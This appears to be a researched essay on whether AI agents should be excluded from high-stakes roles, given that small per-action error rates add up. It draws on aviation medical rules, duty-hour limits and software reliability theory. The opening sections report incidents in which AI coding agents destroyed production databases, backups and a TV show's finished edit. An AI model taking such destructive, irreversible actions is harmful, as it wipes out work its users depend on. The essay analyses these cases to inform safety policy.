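# Which roles should exclude AI agents, given that every action carries some risk of error

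## How small error rates add up over many actions

AI agents are software systems, built on language models, that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as databases, web browsers and payment services. Companies use them for programming, customer service, sales and finance. Agents make mistakes, as people do, but a single model can take millions of actions in a day, so even a very low error rate can produce many errors. The question is which jobs or decisions should exclude agents for this reason, which should require agents to stop for approval, and which need neither restriction. This question covers only ordinary mistakes, since agents that deliberately evade oversight raise different problems.

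On the night of February 26, 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. As he recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), he went against the agent's advice and put the new site into the same configuration as an older platform for online courses, which saved perhaps five or ten dollars a month. Terraform, the tool that manages such configurations, keeps a file listing what exists. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so the agent started building duplicates of things that were already there. He stopped it, told it to delete the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old file across. The agent loaded the file, which listed the whole course platform, and then ran Terraform's command to destroy everything on the list. This deleted two and a half years of students' homework and projects,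 along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

Grigorev blames himself, and several of the mistakes were his. But each step looked reasonable at the time. For example, he read the agent's proposal to use the destroy command, thought it was logical, and let the agent run it.

### Terms

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares definitions from two companies. OpenAI emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) adds that the language model determines the actions, their order and their number while the task is running, so nobody can list the steps in advance.

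Here an *AI agent* is a system built on a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, without a person directing each one. An *action* is a step that changes something outside the agent, such as making a payment, writing a prescription or deleting a file. Reading a file is a step but not an action. The *per-action error rate*, written p, is the probability that a single action is wrong. A *serious error* is one that causes large harm that can't be undone with reasonable effort or expense. A *role* is the set of tasks and powers that come with a job, such as pilot, pharmacist or database administrator.

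An *exclusion* is a rule that an agent may not hold a role or make a certain kind of decision. A *checkpoint* is a point at which the agent must stop until a person or another system approves the next action. Grigorev chose an exclusion after the incident. The agent may still draft a plan, but he reviews it and runs every command himself. Claude Code has a milder rule, a checkpoint that by default asks for approval before each action. Nolan (2026) reported in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* that some programmers switch this off to save time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new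 users, so they had at least partly replaced approving actions beforehand with interrupting the agent as it worked.

### The arithmetic

Suppose an agent takes n actions, each wrong with probability p, and suppose the errors are independent, meaning that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a given action is right is 1 − p. The chance that all n are right is that number multiplied by itself n times, (1 − p)^n. So the chance of at least one error is

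1 − (1 − p)^n

and the expected number of errors, the average over many such runs, is simply np.

If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error on each action and takes a million actions, it will make 100 errors on average and almost certainly at least one. Most of these errors may be trivial. If 1 error in 1,000 is serious, the agent will make one serious error per 10 million actions on average. Over a million actions, the expected number of serious errors is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is about 9.5%.

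| Error rate | Expected errors in a million actions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |

As the last row shows, an agent has a 99% chance of making no errors in a million actions only if p, its error rate per action, is about 1 in 100 million or lower. That is ten thousand times lower than the rate in the example.

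If the agent takes its million actions every day, a 9.5% daily chance of at least one serious error, or an average of 0.1 a day, adds up to about 36 serious errors a year. Such volumes are realistic. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reports the business software company's own count of 7.2 billion tasks by its AI agents and features in one quarter, or roughly 78 million a day. Salesforce counts processed prompts and completed chains of reasoning as tasks, as well as tool uses, so many of these tasks are not actions in the sense above. If only one in 78 were, that would still be a million actions a day.

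### Chains and volumes

The same formula applies to two different situations. In a *chain*, the actions belong to one long task, and a single mistake can ruin all of it. In a *volume*, the actions are separate, and each mistake harms a different person.

In a chain of steps, an agent that gets 99% of them right has less than an even chance of a flawless run by step 69 (Wang, Wen and colleagues, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a task can be for a chosen chance of success. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step, a task can be about 6,900 steps long for a 50% chance of success, but only about 100 steps for a 99% chance. Halving the error rate doubles both lengths. This is why small gains in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible, and why an agent's *time horizon* (the length of task,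 in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability) shrinks so much when the stated probability rises from 50% to 99%.

These figures assume, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* states, that every step is equally accurate and independent of the others, and that the agent never corrects itself. Real agents sometimes notice and fix their mistakes. Even when they don't, the result is often just a visibly failed task that somebody runs again. It becomes a disaster when one of the actions causes permanent damage, as Grigorev's destroy command nearly did.

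When a system handles many separate tasks, it can work well overall and still harm individuals. A pharmacy system that fills 999,900 out of a million prescriptions correctly has not failed as a system, but it has given a hundred people the wrong medicine. The correct prescriptions don't make up for those errors, which may go unnoticed because the system keeps working. The most useful measure is the expected number of errors, np, where n is the number of actions and p is the chance of error in each. The probability of at least one error is less useful because it soon gets close to 1 and then barely changes as n grows.

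If 20,000 people each take 50 such actions a day, they also take a million in total and, at the same p, make a hundred errors. Volume therefore doesn't distinguish agents from people where the work would get done anyway. The difference has to come from a higher or lower p, from extra work that nobody did before, or from the way the errors cluster.

### Severity, reversal and detection

The expected number of serious errors that get through is the product of four things: the number of actions, the error rate, the share of errors that are serious, and the share of serious errors that nobody catches in time. Cutting any one of these tenfold cuts the total tenfold, so a more accurate model is only one of the available remedies. For example, an operator who expects 0.1 serious errors per million actions can reduce that to 0.01 by using a model that errs a tenth as often, adding a reviewer who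 catches 90% of the serious errors that would otherwise get through, or blocking the agent from taking the actions that cause 90% of them.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* uses a similar scheme to decide how much monitoring an agent needs. The amount depends on the stakes of the agent's actions (scheduling a meeting versus handling a patient's data), whether those actions are reversible (work in a test environment versus a bank transfer), and what the agent's design enables it to do, such as picking its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions.

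Whether an error can be undone can matter more than anything about the agent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an October 2026 case in which an agent with access to a production server wiped the finished season of a Swedish competition show. The mistake was similar to the one in Grigorev's case, but here the backup system had failed, and the editors had to recut the season from raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, attributed the loss to "the human factor" rather than AI, which is fair if that includes the failed backups.

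Detecting errors helps less when an agent acts quickly. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records an April 2026 case at a company that runs software for rental businesses. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours. A person watching the screen is unlikely to be able to step in within nine seconds, so that kind of action has to be checked before the agent takes it.

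Anthropic had its own model classify 998,481 uses of tools by customers' agents and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. Of all the uses, about 80% came from agents with some kind of safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. If agents made an error in 1 of every 10,000 actions, and errors were equally likely in reversible and irreversible actions, there would be about 0.8 irreversible errors per million actions. This estimate is rough, and it is less alarming than it sounds because Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer.

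### When errors are not independent

Errors are often not independent, though assuming they are simplifies the arithmetic. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents in long tasks, treats the compounding of independent errors as a baseline for comparison rather than a confirmed law. In the findings it reviews, runs tend to either go fine or go badly off course, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

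One error in a chain of actions tends to make another more likely. The *hazard rate*, the chance of failing in the next moment of a task given no failure so far, can therefore rise after an unnoticed error. Wang and colleagues cite an older programming agent whose code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. They acknowledge that harder tasks may explain part of that gap. They also work through a small model with made-up numbers. At each step, a run with no hidden error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with a hidden error has a 5% chance of failing for good. About one run in ten survives 100 steps if hidden errors are never repaired, compared with about six in ten if each error has a 25% chance of repair at every step. Over a long task, noticing and repairing errors can therefore matter as much as avoiding them.

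When agents take many actions, the problem is *correlated errors*, which several agents, copies or checkers tend to make on the same cases. Ten thousand copies of one model share the same blind spots, while ten thousand pharmacists mostly have different ones. Correlation doesn't change the expected number of errors, but it makes them cluster. Suppose a hundred errors are expected in a million actions, but they come only in batches of a thousand because a new drug name or a changed form causes every copy to make errors at once. Then about nine in ten runs of a million actions contain no errors, and the remaining one contains a thousand or more. Correlation also weakens review, because a checker that shares the agent's blind spot is likely to miss the errors it causes.

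### What a clean record proves

When an agent has made no serious error so far, the standard way to put an upper limit on its error rate is the *rule of three*. If n independent trials show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains the rule for surgeons. If the true risk is r, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives the highest risk compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, which is very close to 3/n when n is above about 30.

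One example is keyhole surgery to remove the appendix or gall bladder. None of the case series in one collection reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. But the true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% per operation in the largest series and 12% in the smallest.

By the rule of three, an operator needs 30 million actions without a serious error to show with 95% confidence that an agent makes such errors less than once in 10 million actions. To show a rate below 1 in 100 million, the operator needs 300 million. The trials also have to be independent. If errors come in batches of a thousand, as above, an agent with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 will usually pass a test of a million actions without a mistake, and an operator using the rule would then wrongly conclude that the rate is below 3 in a million.

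The rule can also overstate risk. 3/n is a pessimistic bound, not an estimate, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using it to compare options. An agent with 3,000 error-free actions looks ten times riskier than one with 30,000, though the only difference may be how long each has been in service.

### Three meanings of "irreducible"

People who say that agents have an irreducible error rate may mean any of three things. Sometimes they mean that the rate is never zero. This is true, and it makes an error almost certain over enough actions. But it is also true of pharmacists and pilots, so it cannot by itself justify excluding agents from roles that people are allowed to fill.

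They may instead mean that the rate is *too expensive to lower further*. Partnership on AI notes that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it, and at some point an operator stops paying. From here on, *irreducible error rate* means the rate that remains after all affordable improvements. People disagree about whether that rate is fixed. Prices fall and designs change, and *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that finished a million-step task by splitting it into single steps.

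An agent's serious errors can also be too rare to measure. Their rate might be 1 in 10 million or 1 in 10 billion, and nobody can tell which without tens of millions of relevant trials. Whether to wait for that evidence is a separate decision.

### Five views

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about what to do. Some would keep agents out of a dangerous role until someone has demonstrated a very low failure rate in it. Others would admit an agent once its errors do no more harm than those of the people who do the work now. A middle position is to license agents in stages, widening an agent's powers as its record grows. Others would regulate actions rather than roles, restricting those such as deleting backups or moving large sums wherever they occur. Some also hold that certain decisions should stay with people even if an agent errs less often than they do.

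## How licences, duty limits and medical rules restrict people in dangerous work

People also make rare fatal mistakes, and regulators have long had to decide who may fly an airliner, drive a heavy truck or operate on a patient. They look for things that predict mistakes, such as poor training, lack of sleep or heart disease, because most pilots never have a fatal accident, and counting fatal mistakes would identify a dangerous pilot only after someone had died. Regulators mainly use licences, limits on working hours, medical disqualification, and rules that two people must act together.

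### Licences and supervised training

When a job requires a licence, people are excluded from it until they show that they are competent. Pilots, for example, must complete the required training and pass the tests before they may fly passengers, and the regulator can keep an applicant out without showing that they are dangerous. The standard of proof is higher when the stakes are higher. *Foundations of operator state monitoring system development in aviation* describes medical and technical evaluations that become more rigorous from private to commercial to military flying.

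Such tests can show that someone can do the job, but they provide little evidence about rare mistakes. Suppose a pilot handles 30 simulated emergencies without an error. By the rule of three, this only shows, with 95% confidence, that the pilot fails in fewer than about one emergency in ten. No person could take enough tests to show a failure rate as low as one in a million.

Supervised practice makes up for some of this. American surgeons train for five to seven years after medical school, treating real patients during that time, according to Northwestern University (2016). *Finding the elusive balance between reducing fatigue and enhancing education* recounts that since 2003, national rules have also required constant supervision of interns, who are doctors in their first year after medical school. Supervision raises the error detection rate at the stage when trainees make the most errors,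 though it doesn't immediately make them more accurate. Proposals to license AI agents in stages draw on this idea.

### Duty limits

Tired people make more mistakes, so many countries limit working hours in dangerous jobs. The National Academies' *Hours-of-Service Regulations* says the limits for truck and bus drivers are meant to restrict time spent on the task and leave time for sleep. These limits apply regardless of a driver's record, so someone with thirty faultless years must stop after the same number of hours as a beginner.

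US airline pilots may fly at most 100 hours in any 28 days and 1,000 hours in any 365 days, according to *Cumulative limitations* in the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations. Airlines may not schedule, and pilots may not accept, flights beyond these limits. The maximum working day depends on when it starts. For a crew without relief pilots, the eCFR's *Table B to Part 117* allows only nine hours if the pilot starts between midnight and 4 a.m.

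Freight truck drivers may drive for up to 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty and must stop driving 14 hours after coming on duty, according to the *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations* from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking. J. J. Keller's *Maximum driving time for property-carrying vehicles*, a July 2026 copy of the rule, also lists weekly limits of 60 hours on duty in seven days or 70 in eight, which reset after 34 hours off. A 2020 revision, the FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers*, requires a 30-minute break after eight hours of driving and allows up to two extra hours in bad conditions. The exact numbers are partly a matter of judgment. The FMCSA leaned toward a 10-hour driving limit in a 2010 proposal, but the limit is still 11 hours.

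Hospitals have tested duty limits in randomized trials. The American limits for residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty, stem from the death of Libby Zion in 1984 under the care of tired residents at a Manhattan hospital. New York State restricted residents' hours in 1989. The national accreditation council limited residents to 80 hours a week and 30 hours in a row in 2003, and cut interns' shifts to 16 hours in 2011.

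*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) compared two schedules for interns in two ten-bed intensive care units in Boston. Each intern spent three weeks on a traditional schedule, with up to 34 hours in a row and about 80 hours a week, and three weeks on one with shifts of about 16 hours and at most 63 hours a week. The researchers randomly assigned which schedule an intern worked in which unit. Physicians followed the interns day and night and recorded possible errors, which two other physicians classified without knowing the intern's schedule.

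Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100.1 on the shorter one. These counts include mistakes caught in time that could have done substantial harm. Serious errors that reached the patient without causing detectable harm fell from 44.8 to 28.6. The rate of preventable injuries did not differ significantly, but the trial had only an 11% chance of detecting a 25% difference.

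Two much larger trials then tested whether hospitals could safely relax the limits. The FIRST trial compared surgical training programs under the standard rules with programs that could give interns longer shifts. Deaths and serious complications did not differ. The iCOMPARE trial randomly assigned 63 internal medicine programs to the standard rules or to flexible ones, with no limit on the length of a shift, for the 2015–16 academic year. It tracked deaths within 30 days among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. Between the previous year and the trial year, the death rate fell from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programs and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones.

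The iCOMPARE trial was designed to count flexible hours as no worse if it could rule out an increase in patient mortality of more than one percentage point. It narrowly met that test, with an upper limit of 0.93 points, so it could not exclude nine extra deaths per thousand patients. That margin may be sensible for choosing between two rosters, but it is far too coarse to detect the rare errors that matter over a million actions.

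These results conflict less than they seem to, because Landrigan and colleagues counted errors, while the later trials counted deaths and complications, which most errors don't cause. Even in the Boston trial, the death rate did not differ significantly between schedules. Longer shifts also didn't always reduce sleep. Interns in iCOMPARE slept about seven hours a day on average, and Penn Medicine reports that those on longer shifts slept no less than the others.

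Staffing may matter as much as fatigue. The Boston hospital used four interns on the shorter schedule instead of three. In a later trial in six pediatric intensive care units, residents made serious errors more often on the schedule without 24-hour shifts, at 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0. But those residents each looked after 8.8 patients instead of 6.7, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the shorter schedule was no longer associated with more errors. Shorter shifts also mean that doctors hand over patients more often, and information can get lost each time.

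*The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) reviewed 108 studies, eight of them randomized. In the randomized trials that measured deaths, shorter shifts made no significant difference to the risk of death (a risk ratio of 1.02, where 1 means no effect). In observational studies, the odds of death were 16% lower with shifts of 16 hours or less, but many of these studies compared the years before a reform with the years after it, and medicine was improving anyway. Excluding studies that spanned more than five years eliminated the apparent benefit of shorter shifts outside surgery.

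Most of the experiments on duty limits came after the rules. *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, the published plan for the iCOMPARE trial, notes that the United States had introduced its limits without evidence that weighed patient safety against doctors' education. The accreditation council dropped the 16-hour limit in 2017, after the FIRST trial. In the year after the 2003 limits took effect, 83.6% of interns reported working longer than the rules allowed, according to *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures*.

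### Medical disqualification and the 1% rule

Aviation once grounded almost anyone with an identifiable medical risk. *Assessing aeromedical risk* (Gray, Bron and colleagues, 2019) recounts that many of the standards had little or no evidence behind them, and that air forces lost so many experienced people that they began to grant waivers. In 1973 the physician Ian Anderson proposed that doctors judge pilots by a standard comparable to the one engineers already applied to aircraft, which accepted about one fatal accident in 10 million flying hours. In 1984 a British workshop on aviation cardiology turned this into the *1% rule*, which bars pilots from flying, even with a second pilot, if their predicted chance of medical incapacitation exceeds 1% a year.

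*Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter in the medical manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, derives a limit for medical incapacitation from a target of one fatal accident in 10 million flying hours. It allows human failure to cause a tenth of these accidents, and medical incapacitation to cause a tenth of those, or one fatal accident per billion flying hours.

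The next step is to work out what a 1% yearly risk means for a flight. A year has 8,760 hours, so 1% a year is about 1.1 in a million per hour, which the rule rounds to one in a million. The rule assumes that incapacitation endangers the aircraft only during takeoff, the initial climb, the approach and landing. In a one-hour flight these take about six minutes, or a tenth of the time. Finally, it assumes that the second pilot fails to recover in one of every hundred such cases. Multiplying the three gives

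1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

which matches the target. This is the risk from one pilot. If both have a 1% risk, the total is two in a billion.

The last factor comes from a single experiment, published in 1984. A British airline staged about 800 pilot incapacitations in a flight simulator at critical moments, with nothing else going wrong. The second pilot took over successfully 399 times out of 400. The rule uses a failure rate of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 400 because crews in a simulator may expect something to happen. The airline also staged 500 incapacitations with other major failures, but the rule excludes that combination as extremely unlikely.

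*Refreshing the "1% Rule"* (Greenhaw and Tvaryanas, 2023) reviewed these factors for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. It assumed two-hour flights and used newer data on the share of time aircraft spend below 1,500 feet.

| Factor | Original rule | FAA revision |
|---|---|---|
| Incapacitations per million hours, at 1% a year | 1 | 1.17 |
| Share of flight time that is critical | 10% | 3% |
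| Chance that the second pilot fails to recover | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100, 1 in 200 or 1 in 400 |
| Fatal accidents per billion hours | 1 | 0.35, 0.18 or 0.09 |

On these figures, the 1% limit is stricter than the target requires. A limit of about 2.8% a year would meet the target if the second pilot fails one time in 100, and a limit of 11.4% would be enough if the second pilot fails one time in 400. The acceptable limit therefore depends on how one simulator study from 1984 is read, and Greenhaw and Tvaryanas suggest repeating it. Canada already accepts a 2% yearly risk, or 5% for a pilot who flies with a certified safety copilot. The FAA had not adopted the 1% rule by 2023.

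There is also reason to be cautious about loosening it, because both versions assume that incapacitation in cruise never leads to a fatal accident. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas list this among the weakest assumptions, and the result is very sensitive to it. If one in a thousand cruise incapacitations ended in a fatal crash, that would add about 1.1 fatal accidents per billion hours, three times the highest figure in the revised column.

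The record so far is reassuring for flights with two pilots. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found 98 cases of pilot incapacitation between 1975 and early 2006, most of them in airline operations. Ten ended in fatal accidents, all with the pilot flying alone. On US scheduled airlines, five pilots died in the cockpit between 1993 and 1998, and none of the deaths led to damage or an operational incident. These numbers are too small to test a target of one in a billion hours, but they suggest that the second pilot makes a large difference.

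The 1% rule applies however well someone flies. A pilot who has never made a mistake can lose the right to fly because of a heart condition, and can get it back only with evidence that the risk is below the limit. That evidence usually comes from other people, such as patients followed in clinical trials after a heart attack. The acceptable risk also varies by role. For an event such as a sudden heart attack, Gray and colleagues suggest it might be below 0.5% a year for pilots, up to 1% if they fly only with another qualified pilot, and up to 2% for cabin crew.

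Even strict medical screening would miss most incapacitations. In two surveys of more than 3,000 airline pilots, about 30% said they had been incapacitated during a flight, and three-quarters of the causes were stomach or bowel trouble, which a medical examination can hardly predict. Few of these pilots thought their case had directly threatened the flight. ICAO's advice includes training in handing over the controls and separate, low-risk meals for the crew, because a second pilot is little safeguard if the same food makes both pilots ill.

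### A second person

The thousandfold reduction in the 1% rule comes entirely from having a second pilot. Without one, any incapacitation in flight would be fatal, whether in cruise or near the ground. To meet the same target, a solo pilot would need a yearly incapacitation risk of about 1 in 100,000. Demonstrating that by the rule of three would take some 300,000 pilot-years without a single incapacitation. ICAO therefore does not apply the 1% rule to pilots who carry the public alone.

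Recovery depends on noticing the problem, which is easy when a colleague collapses and much harder when someone looks well but keeps working badly. Crews therefore follow a "two communication" rule, under which they should suspect incapacitation if a colleague fails to respond properly to two spoken messages, or to a single one about a significant departure from procedure or the flight path. This doesn't always work. In one report quoted in the ICAO chapter, a captain twice descended through the assigned altitude, by 400 and 500 feet, while the other pilot made every required call and added warnings. According to the chapter, training has been highly effective against physical incapacitation but seems less effective against mental incapacitation.

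Aircraft makers and airlines in Europe now want to let one pilot fly during cruise while the other sleeps. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025) objects that this removes the second pilot on whom the medical rules depend. A pilot who suddenly loses consciousness may not be able to wake the other, who may be groggy anyway. Sensors that could detect incapacitation either don't exist or aren't reliable enough. There are also ordinary problems, such as a lone pilot needing the toilet. The paper calls for tailor-made studies before any approval, which would put the burden of proof on those who want to remove the safeguard. A pilots' union with an obvious interest in the outcome reprinted the article, but Simons, Maher and colleagues are specialists in aviation medicine, and their main objection follows from the medical rules themselves.

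Other two-person rules block an action until the second person agrees, as when a bank requires two signatures on a large payment. This suits actions that are hard to reverse. The second pilot's job, by contrast, is mainly to recover after something has gone wrong, and there is usually time for that when the aircraft is cruising.

### What carries over to AI agents

Software doesn't tire, so there is no reason to limit an agent's hours. A daily cap on actions would reduce errors only by reducing the work, whereas duty limits are meant to make each hour of work safer. It makes more sense to cap the number of steps between checks, since a regular check could stop one unnoticed error from leading to others, roughly as rest interrupts fatigue.

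Licences are harder to transfer to AI agents, because a pilot's licence covers one person, who can fly at most 1,000 hours a year, or 40,000 hours over a forty-year career. Ten thousand copies of an agent would work that long in four hours, so a weakness that the examiners missed could do far more harm before anyone withdrew the licence. But examiners could also test an agent in millions of simulated emergencies, if the simulation is cheap and realistic enough, whereas a pilot might face 30. Regulators could reasonably ask for more proof from an agent than from a person, because more can be obtained.

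A company can also replace the model behind an AI agent overnight, or change its instructions and tools. An earlier clean record may then be poor evidence about the new version, so any re-examination would have to be timed to these changes. Regulators can re-examine surgeons on a fixed schedule because a surgeon changes little in a few months.

Medical rules rely on decades of data about which conditions precede which failures. Operators would need similar predictors for agents, such as the kinds of input on which a model tends to make mistakes. A failing agent also tends to resemble a pilot who looks well and keeps working, but performs badly. It may answer every message fluently, so the two-communication rule would be of little use.

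A second copy of the same model has the same blind spots, so both copies can fail together, as two pilots can if they eat the same contaminated meal. A different model may be a better safeguard. Agents also differ from pilots in how they can be sanctioned. A pilot who accepts an illegal assignment can lose a career, which gives pilots their own reason to refuse. With an agent, regulators have to direct the rule and the penalty at the company that builds or runs it.

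The method behind the 1% rule applies to AI agents better than the number does. An operator can start from a tolerable rate of harm and work backwards to the error rate an agent may have. Suppose the operator tolerates one uncaught serious error per billion actions, one error in ten would be serious, and reviewers miss one serious error in a hundred. The agent may then err once in a million actions. If the reviewers actually miss half of the serious errors, it may err only once in 50 million actions. Aviation had at least one simulator study to help estimate how often the second pilot fails, and an operator would need a comparable measurement of its own reviewers before relying on such a calculation.

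## The case for excluding agents until very low failure rates are demonstrated

Engineers who design aircraft or nuclear plants start with a maximum acceptable rate of catastrophe. They give each part of the system a share of that risk, and whoever wants to use a part must show that it stays within its share or leave it out. The same rule for AI agents would require operators to demonstrate a very low failure rate before an agent starts work in any role where one failure can kill many people.

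The operator bears the burden of proof because wrongly rejecting an agent and wrongly accepting one hurt different people. Statisticians call the chance of rejecting a good system the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. A regulator who wrongly rejects an agent costs its maker money and delays any good it would have done, but wrongly accepting one exposes passengers or neighbors to a danger they never agreed to, and the regulator may learn of the mistake only from an accident.

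### Failure targets

In civil aviation, each failure condition that could be catastrophic should occur less than once per billion flight hours. Sofema Aviation Services (2024), a training company, traces this number to accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million hours from operational and airframe causes, and roughly a tenth of these were due to failures of the aircraft's systems. That suggests a limit of one accident per 10 million hours for all systems together. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the last step assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total, or one per billion hours.

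The rate is an average. The FAA's current guidance on system safety, *AC 25.1309-1B*, defines it as the number of failures expected over the life of all aircraft of a type, divided by their total flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a thousand aircraft flying for 30 years at the target rate would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. The target is not excessive, since each aircraft has many critical systems.

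Other industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), with one set of failure limits for systems that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for systems that run continuously. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) lists these limits alongside the amount of failure-free experience needed to support each with 95% confidence. These amounts follow the rule of three.

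| Level | Failures per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 1 in 10 | 30 | below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | below 1 in 100 | 300 | below 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | below 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | below 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

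The last figure is about 34,000 years. The standard sets these limits for a complete safety function, such as shutting down a reactor, but not for the software inside it.

### Why testing falls short

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli (1993), explain why nobody can confirm the aviation target by testing software. They first treat the program as a black box, feeding it inputs and counting failures without looking inside. The risk builds up over many inputs as it does over an agent's actions. A flight computer that handles 10 inputs a second processes 360,000 on a ten-hour flight. To keep the risk for the whole flight to one in a billion, the chance of failure on each input has to be below about 3 in a million billion.

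A computer that fails about once in 10 billion hours would run for more than a million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by calculating what a tester should expect from software that has not yet failed. If the software has run for T hours without failing, and the tester knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is T/(T + t), which is 50% when t equals T. So for an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the tester must already have seen a billion, or about 114,000 years. A tester with good prior reasons to trust the software needs less testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on those reasons. For a thousand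 hours of testing to support an expected life of a million hours, the tester must have expected close to a million before testing began.

Engineers fix the faults they find and keep testing. *Reliability growth models* use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict the failure rate after the latest fix, and might reduce the testing needed. Butler and Finelli tried this approach on an experimental program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining faults would so rarely cause failures.

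Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. At the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the average wait then expected before the next failure, and at the 130th it was 70 times. A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, which testing done before the fix can't detect.

A company's good development methods don't guarantee that its next product will meet the target. If all n of its earlier products met the target, then with no other information, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten still leave a 1 in 12 chance of missing it. Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may not match the world, and most tasks that people give to agents have no complete specification.

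### Redundancy

Engineers often build very reliable machines by duplicating less reliable parts. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on every output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in any hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

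Testers cannot confirm that versions fail independently at this level, because joint failures are too rare to observe. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, a joint failure would occur about once in 3 billion hours. If joint failures instead occurred once in 10 million hours, a century-long test would still have about a 92% chance of showing none. The testers might then assume independence and overstate the system's reliability 300-fold.

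Even when teams never speak to each other, their programs can be expected to fail together. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Experiments on programs of ordinary reliability have found this pattern. Redundancy still helped, but much less than it would have if the failures were independent.

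### What aviation accepted instead

Software can be extremely reliable even if nobody can prove it beforehand. The committee that wrote aviation's software guidance concluded that no available method could estimate software error rates with enough confidence, so it set no numerical limit on them and prescribed good development practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini considered this approach insufficient.

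Airliners with computerized controls went into service without a measured one-in-a-billion failure rate for their software, and their safety record has been good. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, acknowledges that the records of recent civil aircraft had borne out engineers' advance claims, though he adds that equally competent engineers had been wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket. The aircraft record counts against excluding agents until their operators have measured a failure rate that low, because the same rule would have kept software out of flight controls that turned out to be safe.

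The best reply is that good development practice is weaker evidence of reliability for agents than for flight software. Programmers write flight software for a narrow purpose, and reviewers can trace each requirement to the code that meets it. Nobody can trace requirements to the billions of learned numbers in a language model. In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) notes that a learned model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and training that produced it. EASA therefore wants evidence about how developers chose and checked the data, as well as tests of the finished system. Such evidence may eventually be persuasive, but it has no record comparable to that of conventional flight software.

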